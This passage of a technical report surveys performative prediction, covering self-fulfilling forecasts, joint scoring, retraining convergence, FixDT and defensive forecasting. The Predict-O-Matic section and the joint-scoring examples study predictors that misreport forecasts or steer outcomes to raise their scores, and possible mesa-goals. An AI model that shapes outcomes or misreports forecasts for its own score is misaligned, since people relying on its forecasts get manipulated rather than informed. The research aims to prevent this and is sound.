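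If such a predictor settles on a report, that report must be a fixed point of f. A report *p* is performatively stable if no other report would score better with the chance of the event held at f(*p*). Under a strictly proper rule, the best report for a fixed chance *q* is *q* alone, so *p* is stable exactly when *p* = f(*p*). Treutlein and Hudson also describe this as a game between two parts of the predictor, whose only equilibria are fixed points. One part chooses a report to match the current belief, and the other chooses a belief to match what will happen given the report.

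Ordinary training can have this effect without anyone intending it. When a program makes a forecast, observes one outcome and adjusts the forecast towards it, the calculation treats the outcome as a fixed number and leaves out the forecast's influence on it. On average, each adjustment therefore follows the stop-gradient. Retraining a model from scratch on data it has influenced is a coarser version of the same process.

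Other kinds of training still reward a forecaster for influencing the outcome. A program that tries out forecasts at random, records the average score of each, and uses the best one will settle on 0 or 1 in the linear example, without representing why those forecasts score well. Treutlein and Hudson describe another case, in which an outer search compares whole learning algorithms by their accumulated loss. Even if each algorithm uses a stop-gradient internally, the search favours any that gets a low loss by influencing the outcomes it predicts.

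A stop-gradient also doesn't ensure that the accurate forecast is a good one. In the bank-run example, the fixed point at 60% is unstable, so a predictor that takes small steps drifts down to 10% if it starts at 59% and up to 90% if it starts at 61%. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer a predictor trained with a stop-gradient to one that maximises its score, because its reports are honest and it doesn't choose among fixed points in pursuit of a goal. They think it is even safer to ask only about things the predictor can't influence.

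### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

Forecasters can sometimes keep a forecast from influencing the outcome it predicts by changing the question. Boeken and colleagues consider a forecast of Covid-19 cases that affects the outcome only through policy. If the forecast puts the chance of many cases above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many. Either way, the forecast is inaccurate. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is accurate whatever the government does.

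This works because the forecast affects cases only through the policy, and the conditional forecast holds the policy fixed. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home, it would have to specify that behaviour too. Boeken and colleagues prove that someone who knows only which variables affect which can be sure that an accurate conditional forecast exists exactly when the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

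However, the forecaster can influence which condition comes about. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains the problem with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a firm wants a product to succeed and must choose between plan A, which would succeed half the time, and plan B, which would succeed a quarter of the time. A forecaster reports the chance of success under each plan, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens under the chosen plan. If the forecaster reports honestly, the firm chooses A, and the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the forecaster instead puts A's chance at 20% and reports B honestly, the firm chooses B. The outcome is easier to predict under B, so the expected score rises to −0.56. Since the firm never tries A, it never sees evidence that the forecast for A was false.

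Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem is general. If a decision-maker always chooses the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can give a single forecaster incentives that ensure the chosen action really is best. Paying the forecaster in proportion to how good the outcome is would work, but the decision-maker would have to put a value on every outcome. Choosing at random, with some chance of every action, would also work, but would sometimes mean knowingly taking a terrible action.

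Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. If a predictable plan raises everyone's score equally, nobody gains from it. The firm can average two forecasts or pick at random which forecaster to believe, but the argument is simplest if the firm is "optimistic", judging each plan by the most favourable forecast it receives. Suppose both forecasters say that A has a 20% chance of success. The firm would choose B, and both would receive a reward of zero. But if one forecaster told the truth about A, the firm would choose A, giving the honest forecaster an expected gain of 0.22 and the other an equal expected loss. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium. Overstating B's chance fails too, because if the firm chooses B, a rival who reports its true chance outscores the liar.

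Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this, so Hudson thinks such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. In online comments, Hudson adds that the rule removes any reward for making the world *less* predictable, because that would hurt all the forecasters equally.

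The same idea works for the unconditional forecast in the linear example, if people respond to the average of two forecasts. If one forecaster announces 50% and the other announces *p*, the second loses on average by 0.4(*p* − 0.5)², so its best reply is also 50%.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The proofs also establish only weak incentives for honesty about rejected actions, unless the decision-maker is willing to choose at random among the acceptable ones. Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training neural networks on a loss that included their influence on the decision. Without joint scoring, the networks became better at predicting the outcomes of chosen actions but worse at predicting those of actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint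 scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decisions improved. The experiment shows that joint scoring can counteract an incentive to steer, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one, because Hudson built the incentive in.

### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

AI safety researchers have argued about that question since 2019, when Abram Demski published a short story called "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". A company has a machine that learns to predict anything its customers ask about, and several characters disagree about what it will do. An intern worries that several self-fulfilling forecasts may be available and the machine will somehow have to choose one. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers towards what has happened, so it might never settle on a self-fulfilling forecast and could keep cycling through different answers. An economist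 compares it to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing events that others didn't foresee. Demski has said that none of these characters speaks reliably for the author, and that the ending was partly meant to suggest that all of them were wrong.

John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would have no special reason to identify that object with itself. It also couldn't use its forecast as evidence while still working out what the forecast would be. John_Maxwell compared the machine to a person who has a brain but must still learn neuroscience by observation.

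Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that machine learning tends to find simple models, and that a model that needs to predict its own behaviour would be simpler if it reused its prediction machinery than if it stored a second description of it. John_Maxwell answered that a model can predict a process accurately without recognising that process as itself. The disagreement matters because a predictor that connects its present answer with its own later effects has taken the first step towards choosing answers to bring about those effects. But the stop-gradient analysis shows that a predictor could make this connection and still have no incentive to choose its answers that way.

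Lukas Finnveden based the argument on training rather than self-knowledge. If a system's forecasts affect the outcomes used to grade it, training will tend to keep models that find fixed points, because their forecasts come true. Finnveden agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the system learned only from data it couldn't affect and then stopped learning.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, develops this second case. He argues that most of what people call predictive training is "postdiction", because the answer already exists when the system guesses it. A language model learning to guess the next word of an old document can't change that word, so training never rewards an attempt to influence it. In this report's terms, the system is an open-loop learner while it trains. Byrnes adds that the usual method of calculating gradients gives some further protection, because it follows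 only the intended steps of the program. If the system happened to corrupt the memory that holds its score, training wouldn't systematically strengthen that behavior.

Byrnes also describes how people can close the loop by accident. Suppose traders secretly read a system's predictions of share prices and act in a way that pushes up the price of any share it predicts will fall. Those predictions keep turning out wrong, so the system learns to stop making them. Its predictions drift towards ones that the traders' actions make true, even though nothing in the system is trying to move prices.

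One reply is that a predictor might steer the world even if training doesn't reward steering. Hubinger suggests that training might produce a system with goals of its own because such a system is a compact way of doing the task, and those goals could lead it to influence the world once people start using its answers. Byrnes thinks this is less likely for a pure predictor than for a robot, because a robot has to plan to succeed, while a predictor would be simpler and just as accurate without the machinery for planning. Hubinger doubts that planning can be separated from prediction so easily, since building predictive models and searching through strategies may already provide the ability to plan. Byrnes doesn't claim much certainty, and I see no way to settle the question from the training objective alone.

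Hudson is also unsure how training a system only on data its forecasts can't affect could teach it to behave well after training, in situations where they can. Such training gives the system no examples that distinguish reporting an outcome from causing it. Hudson suggests mixing in simple artificial cases where a forecast does influence a decision, and scoring them so that the system gains nothing by steering the outcome, though it might learn to behave well only in cases like these.

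Self-fulfilling forecasts may not require self-knowledge either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a sequel to John_Maxwell's post, considers a predictor that believes there is another system whose predictions always seem to come true. If the predictor revises its account of the future until it is consistent with that system's predictions, it can arrive at a self-fulfilling prophecy.

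In the exchange, Demski argues that a predictor which ignores its influence still has that influence. If it searches for fixed points, something has to select among them, and that selection in effect determines what happens. If it doesn't, its forecasts may still drift to a fixed point, or they may stay wrong indefinitely. Demski imagines someone who often asks the predictor what they are going to do, and who tends to do what it answers. At first the answers are ordinary predictions. They make the person's behaviour slightly more regular, the predictor learns the more regular pattern, and its next answers reinforce it. Over time, the predictions that work best as suggestions persist. The person and the predictor together optimise the person's behaviour to be predictable, although neither has that goal.

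## Whether repeated learning settles

Whether such a drift stops depends on how strongly people react to the forecasts. Suppose the response is linear, with f(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and the forecaster knows nothing about it. Each month she announces a probability, observes how often the event happens, and announces that frequency the next month. If she starts at 90%, the event happens 74% of the time, so her next forecast is 74%, followed by 64.4%, 58.6% and 55.2%. Each forecast is 0.6 times as far from the fixed point at 50% as the one before, so after ten months she is within about a quarter of a percentage point of it.

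Suppose a navigation app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a road. Drivers avoid the road when a jam looks likely, so let the actual chance of a jam be 1.25 − 1.5*p*, where *p* is the forecast, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 50% would be accurate. But if the app starts at 60% and learns in the same way, its next forecasts are 35%, 72.5%, 16.25% and 100%. After that it alternates between 0% and 100% forever.

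Whether repeated learning settles at a fixed point depends on the slope of f there. If the slope is between −1 and 1, each round shrinks the error and the fixed point is attracting. A steeper slope in either direction makes the error grow each round, so the fixed point is repelling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives medical examples of negative and positive slopes. Hospitals follow up patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, which prevents some readmissions and makes the slope negative. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a high predicted risk of death, which can cause the death and makes the slope positive.

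Smaller steps fix the app's problem. If the app moves only a fifth of the way from its last forecast to the observed frequency, it halves its error each time and settles at 50%. Smaller steps don't help where the slope is above 1, which is why even small steps led away from the 60% fixed point in the bank-run example.

### Retraining a whole model

Most models make many forecasts at once and have many adjustable numbers, or parameters. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues extended the analysis to such models in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that began this field. They write θ for the list of parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and they call D the distribution map. For example, when a bank scores loan applicants, the applicants adjust whatever they can to get a better score. If the effort an adjustment takes grows with the square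 of its size, each applicant changes each adjustable feature in proportion to the weight the bank gives it.

Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the model's loss on a data point *z*. Its performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on D(θ), the data it produces, so refitting it to those data changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues study repeated risk minimisation, a form of retraining in which the learner uses a model, collects the resulting data, switches to the model that fits those data best, and repeats the process.

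A version of their coin example shows how stable and optimal models differ. Suppose that, without any influence from forecasts, one type of coin lands heads 70% of the time and another type 30%. The model has a single parameter, θ, and forecasts heads with probability 50% + θ for the first type and 50% − θ for the second. A higher forecast of heads makes heads more likely, so the first type actually lands heads 70% + 0.2θ of the time and the second type 30% − 0.2θ. For the first type, the stable model forecasts 75%, which is accurate, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model forecasts 83.3%, although the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. Its error is slightly lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

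### When retraining converges

The main theorem of the 2020 paper uses three constants.

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react. If two models' parameters are a distance *d* apart, their data distributions are at most ε*d* apart. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the least total movement of probability that turns one into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
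- The strong convexity γ is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, a distance *d* apart. Retraining from θ produces G(θ), the model that best fits D(θ).

1. The data from θ and θ′ differ by at most ε*d*.
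2. At G(θ′), the average loss on D(θ′) has zero slope, because G(θ′) is its minimum. Switching to the data in D(θ) changes the slope there by at most βε*d*.
3. On D(θ), the slope at a distance *r* from the minimum is at least γ*r*. So G(θ′) is at most βε*d*/γ away from G(θ).

(If a minimum lies at the edge of the allowed range, an inequality replaces the zero slope and the result is the same.) One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one stable model, and after *t* rounds the learner's distance from it is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the starting distance.

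For a single probability and the Brier loss, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of f. The condition then reduces to the rule that the slope must stay between −1 and 1. The ratio for the first forecaster is 0.6, as we found.

Weak influence alone doesn't guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions doesn't hold. Suppose the loss is *y*θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data are *y* = 0.01θ. If *y* is even slightly positive, the best fit is θ = −1. That makes *y* negative, so the next best fit is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two extremes although the data hardly move. This happens because the loss is linear in θ, so its curvature γ is zero. A learner can add curvature by penalizing large parameters. With a penalty of θ², θ converges quickly to zero in this example.

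*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data that the model only partly influences. If a fraction α of the effect is missing in every round, the ratio falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ, so when α is a half, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes results by Celestine Mendler-Dünner and others for learners that see one data point at a time. Such a learner can put each small update into use at once or collect many before replacing the model. Both methods reach a stable model under similar conditions, but at different speeds.

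*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) links stability to regret. A model is stable if no alternative would have done better on the data that actually occurred, which is the same comparison used to measure ordinary regret. Optimality corresponds to policy regret. The shop that used Hedge to set its prices found a stable price, the high one, but the low price was optimal.

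### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and optimal models can be at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. When this limit is small, retraining can be an easy way to get close to the optimal model. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that the limit can be so large that it excludes no model, and that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of all.

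Their counterexample is a short formula, which we can illustrate with a bookshop. The owner stocks θ thousand titles, where θ is at most 10, and *z* thousand customers come. Profit, in suitable units, is θ*z* − θ²/2. More titles attract more customers, with *z* = 0.8θ, but the owner doesn't know this. Each year she chooses the stock that would have been most profitable with last year's number of customers.

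| Year | Titles (thousands) | Profit she expects | Customers (thousands) | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 8 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |

Every year she expects a small improvement, and every year profit falls by more than a third. In this example β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.8, so the theorem applies and retraining converges. The result is an empty shop with no customers, which is the only stable choice and the least profitable one. The upper bound on the distance between the stable and optimal choices is 16 thousand titles, which is useless because the maximum stock is 10 thousand.

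In this family of examples, the stable model is the worst one when the sensitivity ε exceeds γ/2β, half the level at which retraining can stop converging. Between these two thresholds, retraining reliably converges to the worst model. The linear forecasting example, with a slope of 0.6, also falls in this range, and its fixed point at 50% was the forecast with the highest expected loss.

Whether that counts against the stable model depends on what the loss measures. The bookshop owner's loss is money, so it counts in that case. The forecaster can lower its expected loss by announcing 0% or 100%, but its forecast is then off by 20 percentage points, and few people who wanted a forecast would prefer that to an accurate one.

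Miller and colleagues identify cases in which a learner who wants the optimum can find it. Under an extra condition on how the data change between one model and another, the performative risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/2β. Every local minimum is then a global minimum, so a step-by-step search can find the optimum. In some other cases the risk is convex however strong the influence. One example is a forecast of an election's winning margin that shifts the margin without changing its variability. The forecaster can't gain by making the outcome more predictable, as she could with a yes-or-no event.

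They also propose a two-stage method. The learner first estimates the distribution map, then chooses the model that would do best according to that estimate. The bookshop owner would have to compare customer numbers across years with different stock, and notice that the customers changed with the titles. A learner that always uses the same model can't make this kind of comparison. The two-stage method also has to assume some general form for the distribution map, and a wrong assumption leaves an error that more data won't remove.

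Much of this theory has not been tested on how real people react. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a population responded to a range of different models. Most experiments take a real but static dataset and add an invented rule for how people react to the model. Trying many models on real people would be slow and expensive, and sometimes unethical. Traffic may adjust to a new navigation app within hours, but loan applicants may take years, and retraining can need many rounds. The survey therefore describes repeated retraining as practical only where the learner can simulate the reaction with little effort.

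The assumptions about the loss are also restrictive, because a neural network's loss is not usually convex in its parameters. One line of work that the survey describes avoids this problem by measuring curvature and sensitivity in terms of the network's outputs. Outputs are also a natural choice because people normally see a model's forecasts and not its parameters. Another line of work drops the convexity assumption and obtains only approximate stability. If several institutions retrain on the same population, their models can converge or behave chaotically.

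### Learning from a sample that has reacted

So far, each new model has learned from the whole population it affects, or from fresh samples of it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that keeps retraining on one sample that reacts to its predictions. In the paper's example, a navigation company tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The company wants to know how well the model will generalise to drivers outside the sample.

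They prove upper limits on the error. When only the sample reacts, the limit has three parts. The first reflects the chance that the original sample was unrepresentative, and the second reflects the variety of models the learner could have chosen. Both shrink as the sample grows. The third depends on *m*/*n*, the share of the *n* people in the sample whose data change in response to the predictions. A larger sample doesn't reduce this part if the share stays the same. The third part also grows with each round of retraining, and it grows exponentially if the data and the fitted models react strongly enough to each other.

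Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records. Job centres can use a model's forecasts to decide who gets training, and effective training makes a forecast of long unemployment less likely to come true. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, a model refitted to the new data would do at most 0.30 nats worse on the population than on the sample. Of this, 0.01 comes from the limited size of the sample and 0.29 from the changes. The limit is loose, since forecasting 50% for every yes-or-no question gives a loss of only 0.69 nats per question. The records contain no forecasts, so the calculation does not measure their effect.

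They then simulated job centres that give training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, starting with those at highest risk, and assumed that the training always works. The upper limit on the error rises as more people receive training. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The simulation shows only that the guarantee gets weaker, because the upper limit can rise while the actual error stays the same. The trade-off is most convincing when the learner knows little about how people react, because it can't correct for the changes it has caused.

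In the worst case behind these limits, drivers in San Francisco trust the app and make its predictions come true, so the model appears to work well. Drivers elsewhere do the opposite of what it predicts, and the company could not tell this from the San Francisco data.

Retraining is still useful because each further round shows how many people react, which helps the learner estimate the share that will react in the population. But the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee in the sequence. Rodemann and colleagues therefore advise using that model for people outside the sample and the later rounds to estimate how large its error might be.

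Influence doesn't always make every aspect of generalising harder. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) derives similar limits for models that sort cases into two classes. In its traffic example, the variety of models available to the learner adds less to the limit than it would if predictions had no influence.

### Choosing among fixed points

When the retraining theorem applies, there is only one stable model, so the learner has nothing to choose. But the bank-run example has three accurate forecasts. Demski's essay *FixDT* (short for "fixed-point decision theory") considers how an agent should choose among several self-fulfilling beliefs, and whether it could learn which ones are available.

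An ordinary Bayesian agent begins with probabilities. A FixDT agent begins with a function *b*, which takes any probabilities *p* that the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would then be correct, in the agent's opinion. The agent must adopt a *p* that satisfies two constraints:

- Epistemic: *b*(*p*) = *p*, so the belief doesn't refute itself.
- Instrumental: of all the *p* that pass the first test, the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

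An open-loop learner is the special case where *b* is constant. Whatever the astronomer believes about the next eclipse, the function returns the same probability. A constant function has exactly one fixed point, so the instrumental constraint makes no difference. In *All of SMK's Comments + Replies*, the online commenter SMK responded to the essay with a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves that lies at the other extreme. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Every degree of confidence is then a fixed point, and a FixDT agent who wanted to live would choose to be certain of success.

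SMK also pointed out that an agent might not reach a fixed point by deliberating, even if one exists. Demski replied that the agent could search exhaustively instead. FixDT is about choosing among fixed points, but conditions that guarantee step-by-step convergence often leave only one. The condition ε < γ/β leaves only one, so FixDT is useful mainly where the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

The theory can also cover ordinary actions. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to turn on whenever the robot is confident that the motor will turn on. "On" and "off" are then both self-fulfilling beliefs, and the robot chooses what to do by choosing between them, so it no longer needs a separate list of possible actions. But it must discover which parts of the world respond to its beliefs, and Demski doubts that it can always do so.

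### Which fixed points a learner can discover

Demski imagines a learner that spreads weight over several candidate functions, one of which is correct, so the problem is realizable. The learner adopts a fixed point of the weighted mixture, observes the outcome, and gives more weight to the candidates that were pulling the forecast towards that outcome. It sees only outcomes, so it can't directly observe the true response to each forecast it might have made.

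In the bank-run example, suppose the learner divides its weight between the true response and a rival function that moves every forecast halfway towards 90%. If the rival has more than about 16% of the weight, the mixture has only one fixed point, at 90%. The learner adopts that forecast, and runs happen 90% of the time. Both functions predicted 90%, so the outcomes don't shift any weight between them, and the learner keeps the same forecast. Like the learner who never pulled lever B, it never tries the alternative, so it never finds out that a forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate.

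Attracting fixed points are easier to discover because an approximate guess is enough. If the learner announces 14%, runs happen 11.9% of the time. This is closer to the fixed point at 10%, so functions that were pulling the forecast down towards 10% gain weight. Near the repelling fixed point at 60%, such functions lose weight. If the learner announces 65%, runs happen 66% of the time, which counts against a function that pulls forecasts towards 60%, even though 60% is a fixed point. Demski concludes that a learner may find the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones. This could be a serious limitation, since the fixed points it can find may be terrible even when there are much better ones.

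*FixDT* illustrates this with a fictional broadcaster, Popular News Network, which reports expert forecasts of bank runs. It reports as accurately as it can, and if several reports would be accurate, it picks the one with the fewest runs. But each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so its reporters keep raising their forecasts. A forecast that starts at ten runs a week would reach about 26 after twenty weeks. A forecast of no runs would be accurate, but it is a repelling fixed point, so forecasts that start even slightly above zero move away from it.

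The executives then ask reporters to cut 10% from every honest forecast. If viewers take the reports at face value, the number of runs falls by 5.5% a week. Demski objects that the reports are no longer probabilities in any useful sense, because nobody is trying to make them accurate, and that viewers who notice the policy can add the 10% back, after which the number of runs starts rising again.

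A similar remedy for the robot would be a motor that shifts the robot's beliefs towards better outcomes before acting on them. That would make good actions attracting, and so learnable. But the motor would then need information about which outcomes are better, and if it had that, it might as well make the decision itself.

The essay sketches reasons for pessimism, and Demski says explicitly that it isn't a formal impossibility proof. One reviewer saw nothing wrong with staying at attracting fixed points, and sketched how an agent could learn what it controls. The agent watches two switches. One responds to its beliefs and the other is random, but the agent doesn't know which is which and gives each possibility equal weight. The responsive switch exaggerates beliefs, so a 60% belief that it will be up makes it go up 79% of the time. The agent can then settle on a 68% belief that the first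 switch will be up. That switch goes up 85% of the time if it is the responsive one and 50% if it is the random one, so the agent soon learns which switch it controls. If the responsive switch instead pulled beliefs towards 50%, the only fixed point would be 50%, where both switches would look random and the agent couldn't learn which one it controls.

Another commenter thought that unlearnable fixed points were no special problem for FixDT. They argued that if an absurd ritual happened to create utopia, no agent would ever find out, and we don't usually blame the agent's theory of learning for that. Demski accepted the comparison, provided the agent would never try the ritual. The commenter also proposed a way to find repelling points. If the learner's beliefs move outwards all around some region, there must be a repelling point inside it, and the learner can try it. Demski answered that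 an agent restricted to its own fixed points can't confirm one it doesn't already believe in, and that a candidate function gains nothing on average by holding the forecast at a repelling point.

The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that once the agent announces a true fixed point, any function that predicts something else is wrong there and should lose weight. That is correct, but the agent must first announce the fixed point. As long as the mistaken function has some weight, it pulls the mixture away from that point, so the agent can't adopt it unless another function happens to cancel the pull exactly. If the agent announced 10% for a few weeks without believing it, it would soon discover that the forecast was accurate, but the epistemic constraint doesn't allow it to do this.

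## Predictors that the world consults or contains

Some worlds have no fixed points, so an agent that may announce only fixed points can't announce any forecast there. Suppose, for example, that a machine reads each forecast, makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50%, and prevents it otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help a forecaster who follows a fixed rule, because the machine can compute the forecast by running the same rule. This is a diagonal argument, which shows that a method fails by constructing a case that contradicts each of its answers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used one against theories of induction in 1963, and the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid used it against calibration in 1985.

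A forecaster facing the machine can't be calibrated in the usual sense. Its 30% forecasts should come true 30% of the time, but they always come true, and its 70% forecasts never do. The machine also can't be in a Bayesian forecaster's hypothesis class unless the forecaster treats its own forecast as an action. One response is to give up on describing the world and require only a slightly weaker form of calibration. The other is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it includes worlds that contain the learner.

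### Randomised forecasts

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated in any world by choosing its forecasts partly at random. This works even if the machine that sets the outcomes has access to every past forecast and outcome, and to the probability with which the forecaster will choose each number today. The machine must fix today's outcome before it receives the chosen forecast.

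In a simple version, the forecaster announces only whole percentages and keeps a running total for each one. The total is the number of times the event happened after that forecast, minus the number of times the forecast implied. Suppose the total is +6 for 49% and −3 for 50%, so 49% has been too low and 50% too high. The forecaster then announces 49% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. If the event happens, a 49% forecast moves its total further from zero and a 50% forecast moves its total closer to zero. If it doesn't happen, the reverse is true. Because 1/3 × 6 equals 2/3 × 3, the expected harm and benefit almost cancel in both cases. In the long run, the average error falls to about one percentage point at most, which is the gap between neighbouring forecasts.

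This protects the forecaster from a machine that can simulate it, but not from one that acts after the forecaster announces a forecast. With such a machine, the event always happens after a forecast of 49% and never after one of 50%, no matter how the forecaster chose between them. Depositors can likewise wait to read a forecast in the newspaper before they act.

### Defensive forecasting

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer found a method in 2005 that works even if the world reacts to the announced number. It needs no randomness, but it achieves a weaker kind of calibration.

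Imagine a sceptic who tests the forecaster by betting. The forecast is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Before seeing the forecast, the sceptic states how many tickets they would buy or sell at each possible price, and this number must change continuously with the price. The forecaster can then always find a price that is safe:

- If the sceptic would buy (or do nothing) at a price of 1, forecast 100%. A ticket that costs 1 can't make a profit.
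- If the sceptic would sell (or do nothing) at a price of 0, forecast 0%. A seller who receives nothing can't make a profit either.
- Otherwise the sceptic would buy at 0 and sell at 1. By the intermediate value theorem, there is a price in between at which they would do neither, and the forecaster announces that.

Whatever happens next, the sceptic gains nothing.

To get calibration from this, the forecaster needs a sceptic who notices miscalibration. Perdomo describes a version called K29, in which the sceptic would buy this many tickets at price *p*:

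S(*p*) = Σ k(*p*, *p*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

The sum runs over past rounds, *p*ᵢ is the forecast in round *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The kernel k measures how similar two forecasts are. If S(*p*) is positive, the event has happened more often after forecasts near *p* than those forecasts implied, so the sceptic buys. If S(*p*) is negative, the sceptic sells.

Suppose the similarity is 1 for identical forecasts and falls in a straight line to 0 for forecasts 10 points apart. Against the contrary machine, K29 begins like this:

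| Round | Forecast | Does the event happen? | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | No | −1 |
| 2 | 0% | Yes | +1 |
| 3 | 50% | No | −0.5 |
| 4 | 25% | Yes | +0.75 |
| 5 | 37.5% | Yes | +0.625 |
| 6 | 44.2% | Yes | +0.558 |
| 7 | 47.5% | Yes | +0.525 |

The proof of the guarantee shows why the forecasts soon cluster around 50%. Let V be the sum of k(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)(*y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ) over all pairs of rounds, which is large if similar forecasts keep erring in the same direction. Each new round adds to V twice the sceptic's gain, which is never positive, and a second term that is at most 1. V is therefore at most T after T rounds, so the similarity-weighted sum of errors around any given forecast is at most √T.

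After 10,000 rounds, the limit is 100. Every forecast between 35% and 45% is at least 55 percentage points too low and has a weight of at least one half in the sum around 40%, so at most about 360 of the 10,000 forecasts can lie in that range. In the long run, nearly all the forecasts are very close to 50%, some just below and some just above, and the event happens about half the time.

A similar approach applies to the conjuror with two coins, who tossed the fair coin only after a forecast above 95%. The forecasts settle just below 95% nine times in ten and just above it one time in ten. Heads then comes up 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95% of the time, although no single forecast would have been accurate.

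Someone who could distinguish 94.99% from 95.01% would still make money from this forecaster. That weakness seems tolerable when people use forecasts to make decisions, because few would act differently on the two numbers. The choice of similarity measure matters more. If the kernel treats all forecasts as equally similar, K29 alternates between 100% and 0% against the contrary machine. It is completely wrong in every round, although its average forecast matches the frequency of the event.

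Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024), in *From Fairness to Infinity*, combine the two methods to predict which connections will form in a professional network. By adding randomness to an algorithm related to K29, they can also satisfy tests with sharp cutoffs, such as whether forecasts between 40% and 50% come true at the right rate. The outcome may depend on the entire history and on the two people, but only in some cases on the forecast. This limit is unavoidable because forecasts of the contrary machine fail such a test whenever the machine receives them.

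### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

The economists who replied to Morgenstern in 1954 proved that an accurate public forecast exists if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives an efficient way to find one without assuming continuity or knowing how people react. The forecaster runs a method such as K29 for *n* rounds on people who react to its forecasts, and saves each round's rule. For each new person, it then picks a saved rule at random and announces that rule's forecast.

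For each test in a set of N tests, Perdomo proves that with probability 1 − δ the average error is at most

(the method's own average error) + 4√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / *n*).

With K29, 100 tests, a million rounds and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2 percentage points. The tests can cover subgroups, so the forecasts can be calibrated separately for smokers and non-smokers. Dropping the continuity assumption matters because institutions often act on thresholds. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

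The theorem assumes that people with the same features always react to the same forecast in the same way, and that the forecast changes only the outcome. Within those limits it answers Morgenstern's objection, at least if accuracy means passing calibration tests. Perdomo argues that passing these tests is too weak a standard. Suppose the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. No single forecast is accurate. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number passes every continuous test to within any margin we choose, and is also performatively stable. But its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here, while always forecasting 0% would give an error of 0.01.

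If the event is a bank run, the calibrated forecast leads to a run half the time. A forecast of 0% would be only one percentage point too low and would cut the frequency of runs to 1%, which makes it hard to insist on calibration. Minimising the error isn't reliable either, because a forecast of 100% has the same error of 0.01 and causes a run 99% of the time. The forecaster therefore has to be told which outcome people want.

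### A market that prices claims about itself

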